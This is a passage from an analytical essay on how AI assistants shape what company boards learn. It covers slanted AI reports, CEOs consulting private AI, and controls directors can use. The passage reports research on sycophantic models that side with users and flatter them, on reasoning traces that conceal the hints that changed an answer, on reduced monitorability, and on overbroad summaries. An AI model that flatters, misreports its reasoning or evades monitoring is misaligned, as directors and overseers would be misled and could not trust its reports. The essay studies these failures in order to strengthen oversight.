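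The report is worth nothing to the board. The board decides correctly on 70 of the 100 projects, approving 30 sound ones and rejecting 40 unsound ones, but it would also have been right about 70 if it had rejected them all unread. Yet because it rejects 40% of management's proposals, an outsider could easily think its oversight was vigorous.

A longer report would not necessarily protect the board. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can gain as much from a bare recommendation that the receiver always follows as from an elaborate report. A stricter standard would help more. If the board approved only projects with at least a 75% chance of being sound, management could get at most 40 out of 100 approved, 10 of them unsound, and the board would be right about 90. But the board would have to commit to that standard, because management knows that a board that cares equally about approving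 unsound projects and rejecting sound ones does better by approving a project that is 60% likely to be sound.

A trusting board may get even less information. If 60 of every 100 projects were sound, the board would approve all 100 without a report, and management would have no reason to tell it anything.

The result depends on several assumptions, and an AI summary meets some of them better than others.

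Kamenica (2019) restricts the theory to decision-makers who understand how the information is generated, so the board must know the reporting rule. This is the least realistic condition for AI, because a director can't see most of the rule and it may change with the next update. A board that is wrong about the rule can do worse than the one in the example. Suppose it believes that the report recommends 30 unsound projects when it really recommends 60. The board then approves 90 projects, and only 40 of its decisions are right, fewer than if it had ignored the report.

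The sender must also be unable to distort or conceal the result once he has it. Software may meet this condition better than people do. An assistant that applies the same instructions to every board pack follows a rule fixed in advance, whereas a manager can read the bad news before deciding how to present it. The condition fails if management generates several summaries and sends the board the most flattering one.

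The two sides must start with the same belief about how many projects are sound. Managers are often more optimistic than directors about their own proposals. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies persuasion between people whose starting beliefs differ. Someone also has to list the possible states of the world. One participant in *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong that applies the model to AI advisers, expects this to be practically impossible in most cases. The labels "sound" and "unsound" are a simplification, since an acquisition can go wrong in ways that neither management nor the board had thought of.

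The 60% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI would sway a real board. But the example still refutes the claim that a board controls its decisions as long as it is rational and free to say no.

### Does it matter that AI has no interests?

One objection is that a language model, unlike a prosecutor seeking convictions, has no stake in the acquisition and so no reason to design a misleading report. Some economists model AI this way. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026), a working paper for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), mentions a model by Huang and Ouyang in which AI advisers are unbiased, unlike human ones, but have difficulty putting soft information into a form they can use.

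However, the persuasion model can apply even if the AI has no goals of its own. It requires a reporting rule and someone who gains from the rule's bias. If management writes the system prompt, telling the AI to begin with the strategic benefits could be enough to bias the result. A vendor wants the company to renew its licence, so it may prefer answers that users enjoy reading. Training can also introduce bias, for example towards agreeing with the user, and researchers have measured several such biases in AI outputs. All of this can happen without anyone intending to mislead the board about a particular deal.

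Having no interests also has the drawback that a language model loses nothing when its forecast is wrong. Weber thought that businessmen knew their own field better than officials did, because a businessman loses money when he miscalculates and an official whose statistics are wrong does not.

Some errors are not biased in any direction, and these need a different analysis. Suppose an assistant misjudges 20% of sound projects and 20% of unsound ones, at random. Out of 100 projects, 30 of them sound, it recommends 24 sound projects and 14 unsound ones. The board is right to follow its advice, because 63% of the recommended projects are sound and the board decides correctly on 80 of the 100.

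| Report, for 100 projects of which 30 are sound | Approved | Unsound but approved | Sound but rejected | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Complete and accurate | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Slanted, and the board knows the rule | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Slanted more than the board believes | 90 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Random errors of 20% | 38 | 14 | 6 | 80 |

A board can't tell from overall accuracy which kind of error it has. If the random errors rose to 30%, the board would decide correctly on 70 projects, the same number as with the slanted report it understands. But the two kinds of error need different remedies. Random errors tend to cancel out, so if three assistants each erred independently 20% of the time, a majority of them would be wrong only about 10% of the time. Three assistants with the same slant would recommend the same 30 unsound projects, and their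 agreement might make the board more confident in them.

### Can directors read the sources or ask a rival?

Directors can also read the papers behind the report, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms raises E. Suppose the board fully investigates a random half of the projects that the slanted report recommends. It would then approve 15 unsound projects instead of 30 and judge 85 projects correctly. Random selection matters because if management knew which projects the board would examine, it could slant the report only on the others.

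This is a good reply, but it assumes that the sources are reliable. A director who has checked an AI summary against the board pack still doesn't know whether the pack describes the company accurately.

Consulting rival advisers is an old way to avoid depending on any one of them. Weber says a ruler facing experts "keeps one expert in check by others". Rulers set up councils in which each expert submitted papers and the other members voted, partly so that no single adviser could push the ruler into a decision. Frederick William I of Prussia hardly ever attended his ministers' meetings. He had them write to him, consulted servants who were attached to him personally, and sent back his decisions as notes in the margin. Weber thinks the king had very considerable influence on the administration.

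But the tsar also had rival advisers. His ministries bombarded one another with long memoranda, and Weber says the tsar was helpless before them because he was an amateur. Rivalry helped the Prussian king more, perhaps because he had his own people to help him judge what the ministries sent. A board is closer to the king's position if management doesn't control its assistant and the assistant has sources besides management's papers. Even two assistants that read the same pack can be useful when they disagree, because a director can at least start reading where their answers differ.

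Both replies apply only when a proposal has reached the board. Directors can't check or get a second opinion on a problem they have never heard of, and the chief executive's own use of AI may affect which problems they hear about.

### What happens when the chief executive has a private AI adviser

Ferreira and Li describe their paper as the first formal analysis of AI's effect on boards. In their model, the board has the conflicting jobs of advising the chief executive and judging whether she should keep her post.

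Shareholders choose how independent the board is, and the board sets the chief executive's bonus. The chief executive makes an effort to find a deal and then assesses it. At the outset, nobody knows how able she is, including her. Without AI, she has an even chance of assessing the deal correctly. She then checks her work and finds out whether she succeeded.

If the chief executive failed to assess the deal herself, she can take it to the board, which will probably assess it correctly and so earn her the bonus. But asking for help reveals that she failed, and a tough board will then replace her because a newcomer is likely to be better. If she says nothing, she loses the bonus but keeps her job, because a chief executive who doesn't ask looks like one who succeeded.

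Let w be her bonus, B the value she places on keeping the job, and π the probability that the board is tough, which Ferreira and Li call monitoring intensity. Let 1−η be the board's chance of solving the problem. She will ask for help only if

(1−η)w + (1−π)B ≥ B

or, put another way, if π is no greater than (1−η)w/B. A board that is too tough therefore hears nothing about her failures. Shareholders may do better with a board that is somewhat friendly to her, even though it will sometimes keep a chief executive it ought to replace.

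If she has an AI system that can solve a share κ of the problems she can't, keeping quiet gives her some chance of the bonus as well as her job, so the right-hand side rises from B to κw + B. The highest monitoring intensity at which she will still speak falls to (1−η−κ)w/B. A consultant could also advise her, but Ferreira and Li stress that she can consult AI privately and at almost no cost.

In the paper's graphs, the board solves 60% of problems, the bonus is 0.04 and the job is worth 0.048, so without AI she will speak up as long as π is no more than 0.50. If an AI solves 20% of the problems she can't, this limit falls to 0.33. Because her job is then safer, shareholders can pay her a smaller bonus, which gives her less reason to ask for help and lowers the limit further, to 0.28.

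If shareholders left the board and the bonus unchanged, asking the board for help would be worth 0.048 to the chief executive and consulting the AI 0.056, so she would keep at least some problems from the board. In the model's equilibrium, shareholders foresee this and choose a friendlier board, and she keeps bringing it the deals she can't assess, so it still gets the information. The harm comes from "AI's availability, not its use", because the friendlier board is less likely to act on what it learns about her. Weak chief executives stay longer, which costs the company money. They gain nothing overall, because lower pay offsets the greater security.

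AI can also make her better at assessing deals herself. She then needs a smaller bonus to make the effort worthwhile, which also weakens her reason to consult the board. In the paper's example, where AI raises her own success rate from a half to two-thirds and can also solve 20% of what remains, monitoring intensity falls to about 0.23. But the company profits from her improved ability, so AI could raise or lower its value overall. The paper also cites a model by Chen and Han with a different mechanism, in which AI gives biased chief executives more precise information and so more scope for biased decisions.

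### Why the board's own AI repairs only part of this

Ferreira and Li then give AI to the board. An AI that solves problems on its own makes no difference, because they assume that the board already solves more problems than the AI does. An AI that makes directors better advisers does help, because the chief executive then has more to gain by asking them. In the example where monitoring had fallen to 0.23, raising the board's success rate from 60% to 80% would bring monitoring back up to about 0.34, compared with the original 0.50. Even if the board improves by as much as the AI it competes with, the chief executive has less reason to ask the board because her bonus has fallen.

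AI would restore the earlier level of monitoring only if it improved directors' advice considerably more than it helped the chief executive. Ferreira calls this unlikely in a blog post on the model, because chief executives use AI daily and most independent directors work part-time. He and Li cite a survey in which AI adoption by top executives rose by more than half in 2025 and chief executives used AI more often than other executives.

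Surprisingly, in the model, an AI that lets the board discover problems for itself, for instance by analysing market information about the company, does not change how open the chief executive is. If the board discovers a problem, it helps her and may dismiss her, just as it would if she had told it, so she is no worse off than if she had disclosed the problem herself.

That conclusion assumes that a chief executive's contract cannot penalise her for withholding information. Ferreira and Li accept that such a penalty would make her more willing to speak if the board could obtain firm evidence against her, but they rule it out because nobody can specify in advance all the problems she ought to report. But many boards would surely treat concealment as worse than failure even without a precise definition of it, and the loss of severance pay or reputation could make being found out worse for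 her than confessing. A board's monitoring AI would then do more good than the model predicts.

The model's board is also very different from Weber's monarch, because it can in principle solve a problem of any difficulty and is limited only by its time and attention. Real non-executives may have decades of experience and still know little about the company's customers. If AI gives better advice than the board does, the model's trade-off disappears and the chief executive doesn't consult the board.

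No data yet show whether companies behave as the model predicts. Ferreira and Li expect that where chief executives use AI more, boards will be less independent, pay lower and dismissals fewer. This will be hard to test, because companies whose chief executives use AI heavily probably use it everywhere else too, and higher productivity could itself change their boards and pay. Krafton's chief executive turned to ChatGPT after a colleague advised caution, which shows how easy it is to find a private adviser, but he was not hiding a failed assessment from his board.

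Bell proposes that management disclose its use of AI in board papers. This would miss the cases that most worry Ferreira and Li, because a deal the chief executive has settled privately with her AI may never lead to a board paper. The board could instead ask her regularly which major problems she has worked on with AI and not brought to the board, although it would still rely on her answer.

The chief executive may also not know that she needs help, whereas in the model she always finds out when her assessment is wrong. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro whose participants largely stopped saying "I don't know" once an AI answer was available. They answered far more questions, were right less often and became much more confident. The participants were not chief executives deciding on acquisitions, but if executives react the same way, a friendlier board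 would not uncover these problems, because the chief executive would think she had already solved them.

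## How does AI change the information that reaches directors?

Before a warning about an acquisition can affect a director's vote, someone in the company has to record it, management has to include it in the board pack, and the director's AI assistant has to retrieve the passage and keep it in the answer. AI can affect all of these steps, because managers now use it to draft papers and directors use it to read them.

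If a warning has a 90% chance of surviving each of the four steps, it reaches the director only about 66% of the time. A risk that management mentions once, mildly, in an appendix is less likely to survive, because it is harder to retrieve and easier to drop from a summary. The losses will therefore tend to fall on facts that someone preferred to play down.

### What management records and uploads

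An assistant can't retrieve what nobody wrote down or uploaded. According to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, Star had allegedly received several warnings, including a KPMG report on weaknesses in its controls against money laundering and a background check that raised concerns about a business associate. An assistant limited to the board papers could not have shown directors anything that the chief executive and general counsel kept from the board. One with access to the company's wider files might have found the KPMG report, but management would normally decide whether directors get that access.

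Even a complete board pack can cause problems. Justice Lee, whom AICD quotes, compared the modern pack to "an electronic publishing project", with executive summaries on top of other summaries, then detailed papers, annexures and technical appendices. He thought each document was sensible but the whole was "oppressive". Such a pack may describe the same risk twice, in a reassuring sentence near the front and in full at the back. A director's plain question probably resembles the reassuring sentence more closely than the technical appendix, so an AI assistant that selects passages by their similarity to the question may select management's gentler version.

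AI may also change the records. Bell asks whether using it to record and transcribe meetings would have a chilling effect on boardroom discussion. If directors keep their doubts to themselves while the software is running, those doubts will be missing from the archive that a later board searches.

A writing assistant can affect what a manager believes about his own proposal. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a version of GPT-3 instructed to argue for one side. GPT-3 has since been superseded. These participants argued for that side more often, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved towards it. In two later experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found similar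 shifts on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not prevent the shift.

A manager who has worked on a deal for months surely has firmer views than someone writing a post about fracking. But if drafting with AI makes him more confident, the director who reads his paper cannot tell, and the manager may not realize it either. A colleague who heard his opinion before he started writing is most likely to notice.

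### What the assistant retrieves and cites

The director in the earlier example asked whether the pack supported the acquisition. If she had asked which customers could end their contracts once the target changed hands, the software would very likely have retrieved the warning on page 312, because her question would have shared several words and ideas with it. But to ask that, she would have needed to suspect the problem already. Retrieval works best for directors who know what they are looking for, and non-executives often don't.

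If the software logs the passages it gave the model for her original question, the vendor or the company secretary could see that page 312 was not among them, but they would have to know that the page mattered. Giving the model the whole pack avoids this failure, but the model can still leave the warning out of its answer.

The passages an answer does cite are easier to check, and directors need to check them because AI assistants often make sourcing errors. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in 2025. For this study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. EBU and BBC report that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was faulty sourcing, which affected 31% of the answers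 and included attributing false claims to news organisations that had not made them. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* adds that 20% of the answers contained invented details or outdated information.

Gemini did far worse than the other three assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The others averaged about 35%, assuming all four answered the same number of questions. A board's risk may therefore depend a good deal on which model its vendor has chosen, and directors may not know which one.

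The figures are also out of date, since all four companies have replaced the models they used then. There were already signs of improvement, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the share of answers to BBC-related questions with significant problems fell from 51% in a February 2025 study to 37% in the EBU's.

A board assistant's task is easier than a news assistant's because it searches a fixed set of company documents instead of the open web. It can still give an outdated figure if the archive holds three years of forecasts and it uses the wrong one. A director who opens the cited page should at least be able to catch sourcing errors easily.

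### What a summary keeps

Some summaries claim more than their source does without stating anything plainly false. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they came from. It looked for three changes that could also occur in a summary of a board paper, such as one reporting that sales rose 8% in six pilot shops over twelve weeks.

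- A summary might drop the quantities and say that the new format raised sales in shops generally.
- It might move from the past tense to the present and say that the format raises sales.
- It might turn the finding into advice and say that the company should adopt the format.

Each version could be true, but six shops over twelve weeks may be too little evidence for it. Peters and Chin-Yee call a conclusion "generalized" if it has any of these three features. Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 had a generalized conclusion. Such conclusions were much more common in the models' summaries of the same abstracts, and asking the models for accuracy often made them more common still.

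| Source of the text | Broad conclusions after a simple request | Broad conclusions after an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee call the Claude models the exception because their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That conclusion is a little too favorable to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its rate was twice that of the abstracts and the difference only narrowly missed statistical significance.

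The measure is strict and counts even a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with". Many of the changes it counts would do a board no harm. But changing "34 of the 40 customers we asked expect to renew" to "customers expect to renew" could matter a great deal if the largest customer was one of the other six or was not asked.

Newer models have since replaced all ten that were tested. The replacements may well be better at avoiding overly broad conclusions, but being newer is weak evidence of that, because several of the newer models in the test did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may be responsible, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, widely applicable statements to careful ones, and the model learns to produce what they prefer. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the text is, cut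 the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. A vendor can usually change that setting, but a director using a board portal usually can't.

People overgeneralise too, though the experts in this comparison did not do so to any significant extent. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which digests research for doctors. The summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion than the experts' summaries. However, those experts had little reason to oversell the research, whereas an executive summary often comes from the person who wants the project approved. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that press officers and marketing departments might do worse than their experts, and a project sponsor's own summary may be no more careful than an AI's.

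The manager who wrote the paper could spot an exaggeration in the summary fastest, but he has little reason to point it out if it helps his proposal. A director can catch it by reading the cited passage, provided she looks for quantities and conditions that the summary left out. She may well not look for them, because the passage will seem to confirm the summary.

The test did not measure whether summaries left out whole findings. Omissions are harder to test for because someone must first decide which facts a good summary must include. Two directors could reasonably disagree about whether a one-page summary should mention the loss of a customer worth 4% of revenue.

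### How the director's own questions change the answer

Most assistants allow follow-up questions, so a director's opinions can become part of the input. A sycophantic model may then repeat those opinions back to her with extra arguments for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The vote had gone against the writer in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

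Cheng and her colleagues then ran two experiments on how sycophancy affects people. In the first, 804 participants read about a hypothetical dispute and an AI response to it. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, people who got sycophantic answers rated themselves (or the person in the story) as more in the right, by about two points in the first experiment and one point in the second. They were less willing to apologise or put things right. They also rated those answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more.

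The experiments involved personal quarrels, and a director may be less attached to a takeover than to her side of an argument with a friend. Both groups used AI, so the experiments do not show whether a sycophantic assistant is worse than none. In an incidental finding that seems relevant to boards, the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. An assistant that treats a takeover the same way might say little about how the target's staff and customers will react.

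A director who knows about sycophancy might test an answer by challenging it, but this works less well with a language model than with a human expert, who will often defend a correct opinion and give up a careless one. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, lists faults that Bell sees in AI, including the "equanimity" with which it may change or withdraw a confident answer when someone objects.

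Suppose an AI assistant concedes 90% of the time when a director's objection is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. If she began with an even chance of being right, the concession should raise her confidence only to about 53%. She will probably feel much surer, because she challenged the assistant and it conceded. A colleague who raised the opposite objection could have got the opposite concession, but neither of them will find out unless they compare their conversations.

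### How far AI can change someone's mind

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far an AI shifts people's opinions when it tries to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

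Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its normal replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation normally and about 12 when restricted. Across the different groups of people and models, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment cannot isolate the number of claims as the cause, but both results are consistent with that explanation.

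Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to persuade people, and a company would not normally give a board assistant that instruction. But a manager could use AI to write replies to directors' questions about his proposal. Even without any intention to persuade, an answer that gives twenty facts in favour of a deal and two against may have some of the same effect. Directors' knowledge of the business gives them some protection, since AI's advantage over human persuaders fell from 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue to 5.4 among those who knew more.

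Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is less reassuring for board votes than for political opinions, because a director typically reads her papers in the days before a meeting and may vote while much of the effect remains. She may have changed her mind back ten months later, but by then the company will already have made the acquisition.

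The tests used models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. The advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly, so newer models probably have it too.

### Why asking for reasons does not settle the matter

A director who doubts an answer will usually ask the assistant to explain it. The model generates its explanation from the conversation so far, without consulting a record of what produced the first answer. If she asks why it left out page 312 and it replies that the risk was immaterial, it may never have assessed that risk, for example because the software did not retrieve the page.

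Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, but it can also omit other things that influenced it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

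Newer models have replaced both, but the problem remains. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, meaning that it is harder for an observer to work out what the model is doing, for example from its written reasoning. Directors are less able to monitor a model than OpenAI's researchers are, because many products show users only a shortened version of the reasoning or none at all.

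Stated reasons are still useful. If the assistant explains that the price is low compared with three similar deals, the director can look up those deals and judge the comparison for herself, whatever led the model to make it. But its reasons may not reveal that the system prompt told it to begin with the strategic benefits, or that the wording of her question pushed it towards a yes. To find that out, someone has to run the same question with and without the suspected influence, as Chen and colleagues did. The vendor could do this easily. A director can reword her own question, but she usually can't remove a system prompt.

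### What AI can find that directors would miss

Most of these tests compare AI's answers with the source itself or with careful human work, which is a higher standard than a busy director's own reading. A director who prepares for three hours at two minutes a page reads 90 of the pack's 400 pages. If she chose them at random, she would have about a 22% chance of reading the warning on page 312, and if she started from the front, she would not reach it. An assistant that found such warnings only 60% of the time would miss many of them, but far fewer than she would.

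The law firm Maddocks reads Justice Lee's remarks in the Star case as accepting, and even encouraging, boards' use of AI, and Clayton Utz concludes from the judgment that AI can help directors deal with information overload. Senior judges are also debating the use of AI in their own work. Vos, who heads the civil courts of England and Wales, complains that critics overlook the hours of drudgery that language models save by producing case summaries and chronologies. He also warns against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, who have biases of their own. He uses language models every day and finds their quality "generally remarkable", though he always checks the results against documents. He acknowledges that AI can give judges help much faster than they can verify it.

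AI could, for example, compile chronologies for a board. If management's latest paper says a new factory will open in November, an assistant with three years of board packs could list every opening date management has given and show that the first was the previous March. Management wrote all of those papers, but no single one gives the history of the delay. The director can check each date in a minute or so. Similarly, a Star director could have asked an assistant for every mention of Suncity, which partly ran an exclusive gaming room at the company's casinos. She would probably have found whatever the packs contained about it, even deep in an appendix.

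AI can also give directors information that management did not supply. Bell quotes the software company Diligent, which offers directors an "AI Board Member" that analyses current and past board materials along with "market context" and identifies risks and gaps before and during meetings. Jørgensen expects such tools to free board meetings from passing on information, leaving more time for challenge and debate. Diligent and Jørgensen both have a commercial interest, since Jørgensen's employer developed the Lloyds boardroom agent. Their claims are plausible, but they describe what the products are for and do not measure what directors learned from them.

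An AI summary can also help each director while making the board as a whole more likely to miss a warning. Suppose that eight directors each read a random 90 pages. The chance that at least one of them reads the warning on page 312 is 87%, and one director is enough to raise it at the meeting. If all eight instead rely on one summary from an assistant that catches such warnings 60% of the time, the board's chance falls to 60%, even though each director is much more likely to learn of the warning than before.

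In practice, directors mostly read the same front sections rather than pages at random. If each has a 5% chance of reaching page 312, the board finds the warning about 34% of the time without AI, and the assistant is a clear improvement. Whether AI leaves a board better informed therefore depends partly on how many of its directors already read the appendices.

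## How can directors control what AI supplies?

A warning can get lost at several stages on its way to a director, so no single control is enough. Mondaq's *Governing the Board’s Own Use of AI*, a law firm's note, suggests that boards treat AI tools as part of their own information and reporting system and apply to them the same discipline they already demand of management's systems. Much of this work happens before anyone asks the AI a question.

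### Setting up the assistant

The company first has to find out what AI its directors already use. Lewis Silkin's *Faster, Smarter, Safer?* (2026) notes that meeting platforms offer AI recaps and transcripts, which are often switched on by default. The board can then choose between a public system and a private one. A private system gives the company more control, but it costs more and fails if directors find it awkward to use. National Law Review's *The Board Director's Playbook* describes a hypothetical director, Sam, who can't open the approved platform on his phone on the way to a meeting. He types the details of a secret acquisition into his personal ChatGPT account, gets a reassuring answer that overlooks an important concern, and quotes it to the board without saying where it came from.

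A private system also needs a list of the sources the assistant may draw on. If the list contains only board papers, the assistant can use only what management selected. EIN Presswire's *Using AI in the Boardroom* suggests that directors also use AI to query public disclosures and market data, as an independent baseline for what management presents. The list could include documents that were not written to promote the proposal, such as internal audit reports and letters from regulators. These should enter the archive automatically, because a manager who uploads them one at a time can leave one out. The company secretary can draft the list and a board committee can approve it. A wider archive costs more to secure and still omits information that was never written down.

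Directors also need to know who produced important figures, when, and with what help from AI. Lumsden (2026), in *AI governance*, wants boards to see why management used AI, how it validated the results, where a person overrode the system, and who is accountable. The overrides may be the most revealing. If a sales model forecast growth of 2% and the finance director changed it to 6%, the board should see both numbers and the reason for the change. Managers can supply this information in a few lines per paper. Another law firm, in a note on Mondaq, proposes that staff who use AI on board papers also warrant to directors that they have reviewed the draft. But a warranty is weak evidence of how carefully they read it.

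If the pack summarises a contract with the target's largest customer, a director should be able to open the contract itself without asking the manager who wants the deal. This access helps only a director who knows which document to open. It requires little beyond access controls, although the company may have to restrict legally privileged documents.

The board should also approve the system prompt, which is often short enough to read in a few minutes. Directors should look for instructions about what comes first, what to leave out and how to treat missing information. An instruction to begin with the strategic benefits is clearly slanted. An instruction to answer in under 150 words may do more damage, even though it looks harmless, because conditions and exceptions are the easiest things to cut. The vendor should run the board's usual questions with and without any doubtful instruction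 and show directors both sets of answers. Even then, the board has not approved the model developer's own instructions and training, which the vendor may not be able to see either.

The model can change after the board has approved everything else. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, now has contract terms on model changes that companies could copy. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change such as replacing the language model, and has five business days to pass on a developer's notice that a model will be retired. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that the contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful. However, most companies have far less bargaining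 power than the federal government. A small change, such as a new way of splitting documents into passages, also might not count as material, though it could determine whether the assistant retrieves page 312.

### Asking the questions

When directors each ask an assistant for a summary, they may rely on different summaries of the same papers. Mondaq's note warns that this could make debate less effective and cause trouble in a later dispute about how the board reached its decision. A board can reduce the problem by agreeing standard questions for each type of decision and giving every director the same answers. For an acquisition, they might include:

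- Which customers, lenders and key staff can leave if the company changes hands?
- Where does an appendix qualify or contradict the executive summary?
- What did management forecast for its earlier acquisitions, and what happened?
- What would a buyer normally want to know that these papers do not contain?

Management will soon learn the questions, which is mostly an advantage. If the board always asks who can leave after a change of ownership, management has to disclose the customer's right to leave or deny it, and a false denial is easier to detect than silence. The questions may also help directors legally. Mondaq's *Deploying AI To Assist Board Decision-Making* draws an analogy with professional advice under English law, where it matters whether the adviser was fit for purpose and whether the director asked all reasonable questions. A board might agree the list in an hour, but the list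 can't cover new kinds of problems, so directors should still ask their own questions.

Each factual claim in an answer should link to its source, and the software should flag any claim without a link. The vendor has to build this feature, and a director needs a minute or two to follow each link. The link shows only that the passage exists, so she still has to judge whether it supports the claim. Showing the passage beside the claim makes this easier. She can then see, for example, that a claim about "our shops" is based on a passage about "six pilot shops". Links don't help her detect omissions, or false statements in the papers themselves.

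The assistant should also say where it is unsure. A label such as "80% confident" is reliable only if about 80% of the answers that carry it turn out to be right. If the board trusts the label when at least 16 of 20 such forecasts come true, an assistant that is right only 60% of the time would pass about one time in twenty. But a board that gets four such forecasts a year needs five years to run this test, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then. A stated reason for doubt is useful immediately. If the assistant reports that the papers give no renewal date for the largest customer's contract, the director can ask management for it. The company can easily request such reasons in the system prompt, but they won't expose errors that the model makes confidently.

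For a major decision, the board can ask for one brief in favour of the proposal and a separate one against it. This is most useful when every director already likes the deal and nobody wants to be the one to object. The briefs cost little to generate, but they double each director's reading. A language model can generate arguments for either side of almost any question, so a persuasive case against a deal is not in itself evidence against it. Directors should compare the facts in the two briefs and give little weight to the number of arguments. If the opposing brief relies on a fact that the other never mentions, management should answer that point at the meeting. Neither brief will include a fact that is missing from the sources the AI was given.

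### Why a second system may repeat the first one's mistake

A board could also put the same question to a second AI system, at the cost of another licence. But two vendors may use the same underlying model, and even different models learn from much of the same text. Both systems may also receive the same damaged file, and if the text extraction lost a table, neither model can report what was in it.

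Suppose each system misses a given warning 20% of the time. If their misses were independent, both would miss it 4% of the time. If half of each system's misses came from a shared cause, such as the lost table, both would miss it about 11% of the time.

The board can make the two systems more independent by giving them different inputs. One might work from the board pack and the other from the target's contracts and public filings. A human analyst is even more independent if he reads the papers before seeing any AI output. He can notice that a table is unreadable and ask for a better copy. But reading the whole pack will take him nearly two working days, so most boards would probably use him only for decisions that are hard to reverse. He may also share management's assumptions if he works for management.

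### Checking a sample of claims

After the meeting, an internal auditor can check what the assistant told directors. Suppose 5% of its claims are wrong and the errors are independent, so that one wrong claim doesn't make another more likely. A randomly chosen claim is right with probability 0.95, and 59 of them are all right with probability (0.95)^59, or about 5%. The chance that the sample includes at least one error is therefore

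1 − (0.95)^59 ≈ 95%

Checking 59 claims at two minutes each takes about two hours. If the auditor finds no errors, he has good evidence that the error rate is below 5%, but he can't conclude that it is zero. If the error rate were 1%, a sample of 59 would contain no errors about 55% of the time, and he would need to sample 299 claims for a 95% chance of including at least one error.

The assumption that errors are independent is often wrong. If the software misreads one spreadsheet, every figure that comes from it may be wrong. In an extreme case, where one summary in twenty is entirely false and the rest are perfect, the overall error rate is still 5%, but an auditor who takes all 59 claims from one summary has only a 5% chance of including an error. The auditor should therefore spread the sample over many summaries.

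The sample also gives a wrong meeting date the same weight as a wrong purchase price. Before the meeting, someone should check every claim that could change the vote, and use the sample only to judge how far the board can trust the assistant in general.

### Finding what the summary left out

Checking a sample of the summary's claims can't reveal omissions, because a missing fact is not among those claims. To find omissions, someone has to list the material facts in the papers and check which ones the summary includes. If she lists twelve and the summary includes nine, its recall (the share of listed facts it includes) is 75%.

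She should make the list before she reads the summary, because otherwise she will tend to list what the summary contains. The manager who proposed the deal shouldn't make the list, since he may sincerely think the customer's right to leave is a minor detail. Two people could also make separate lists, to show the board how much reasonable readers disagree about what is material.

A score of 75% is poor if the three missing facts could stop the deal, so the auditor should report which facts are missing as well as how many. Twelve facts are too few to rate an assistant, because one that keeps only 60% of material facts in the long run would still keep at least nine of twelve about 23% of the time. An assistant could also raise its score by writing ten pages instead of one, so scores are comparable only for summaries of similar length.

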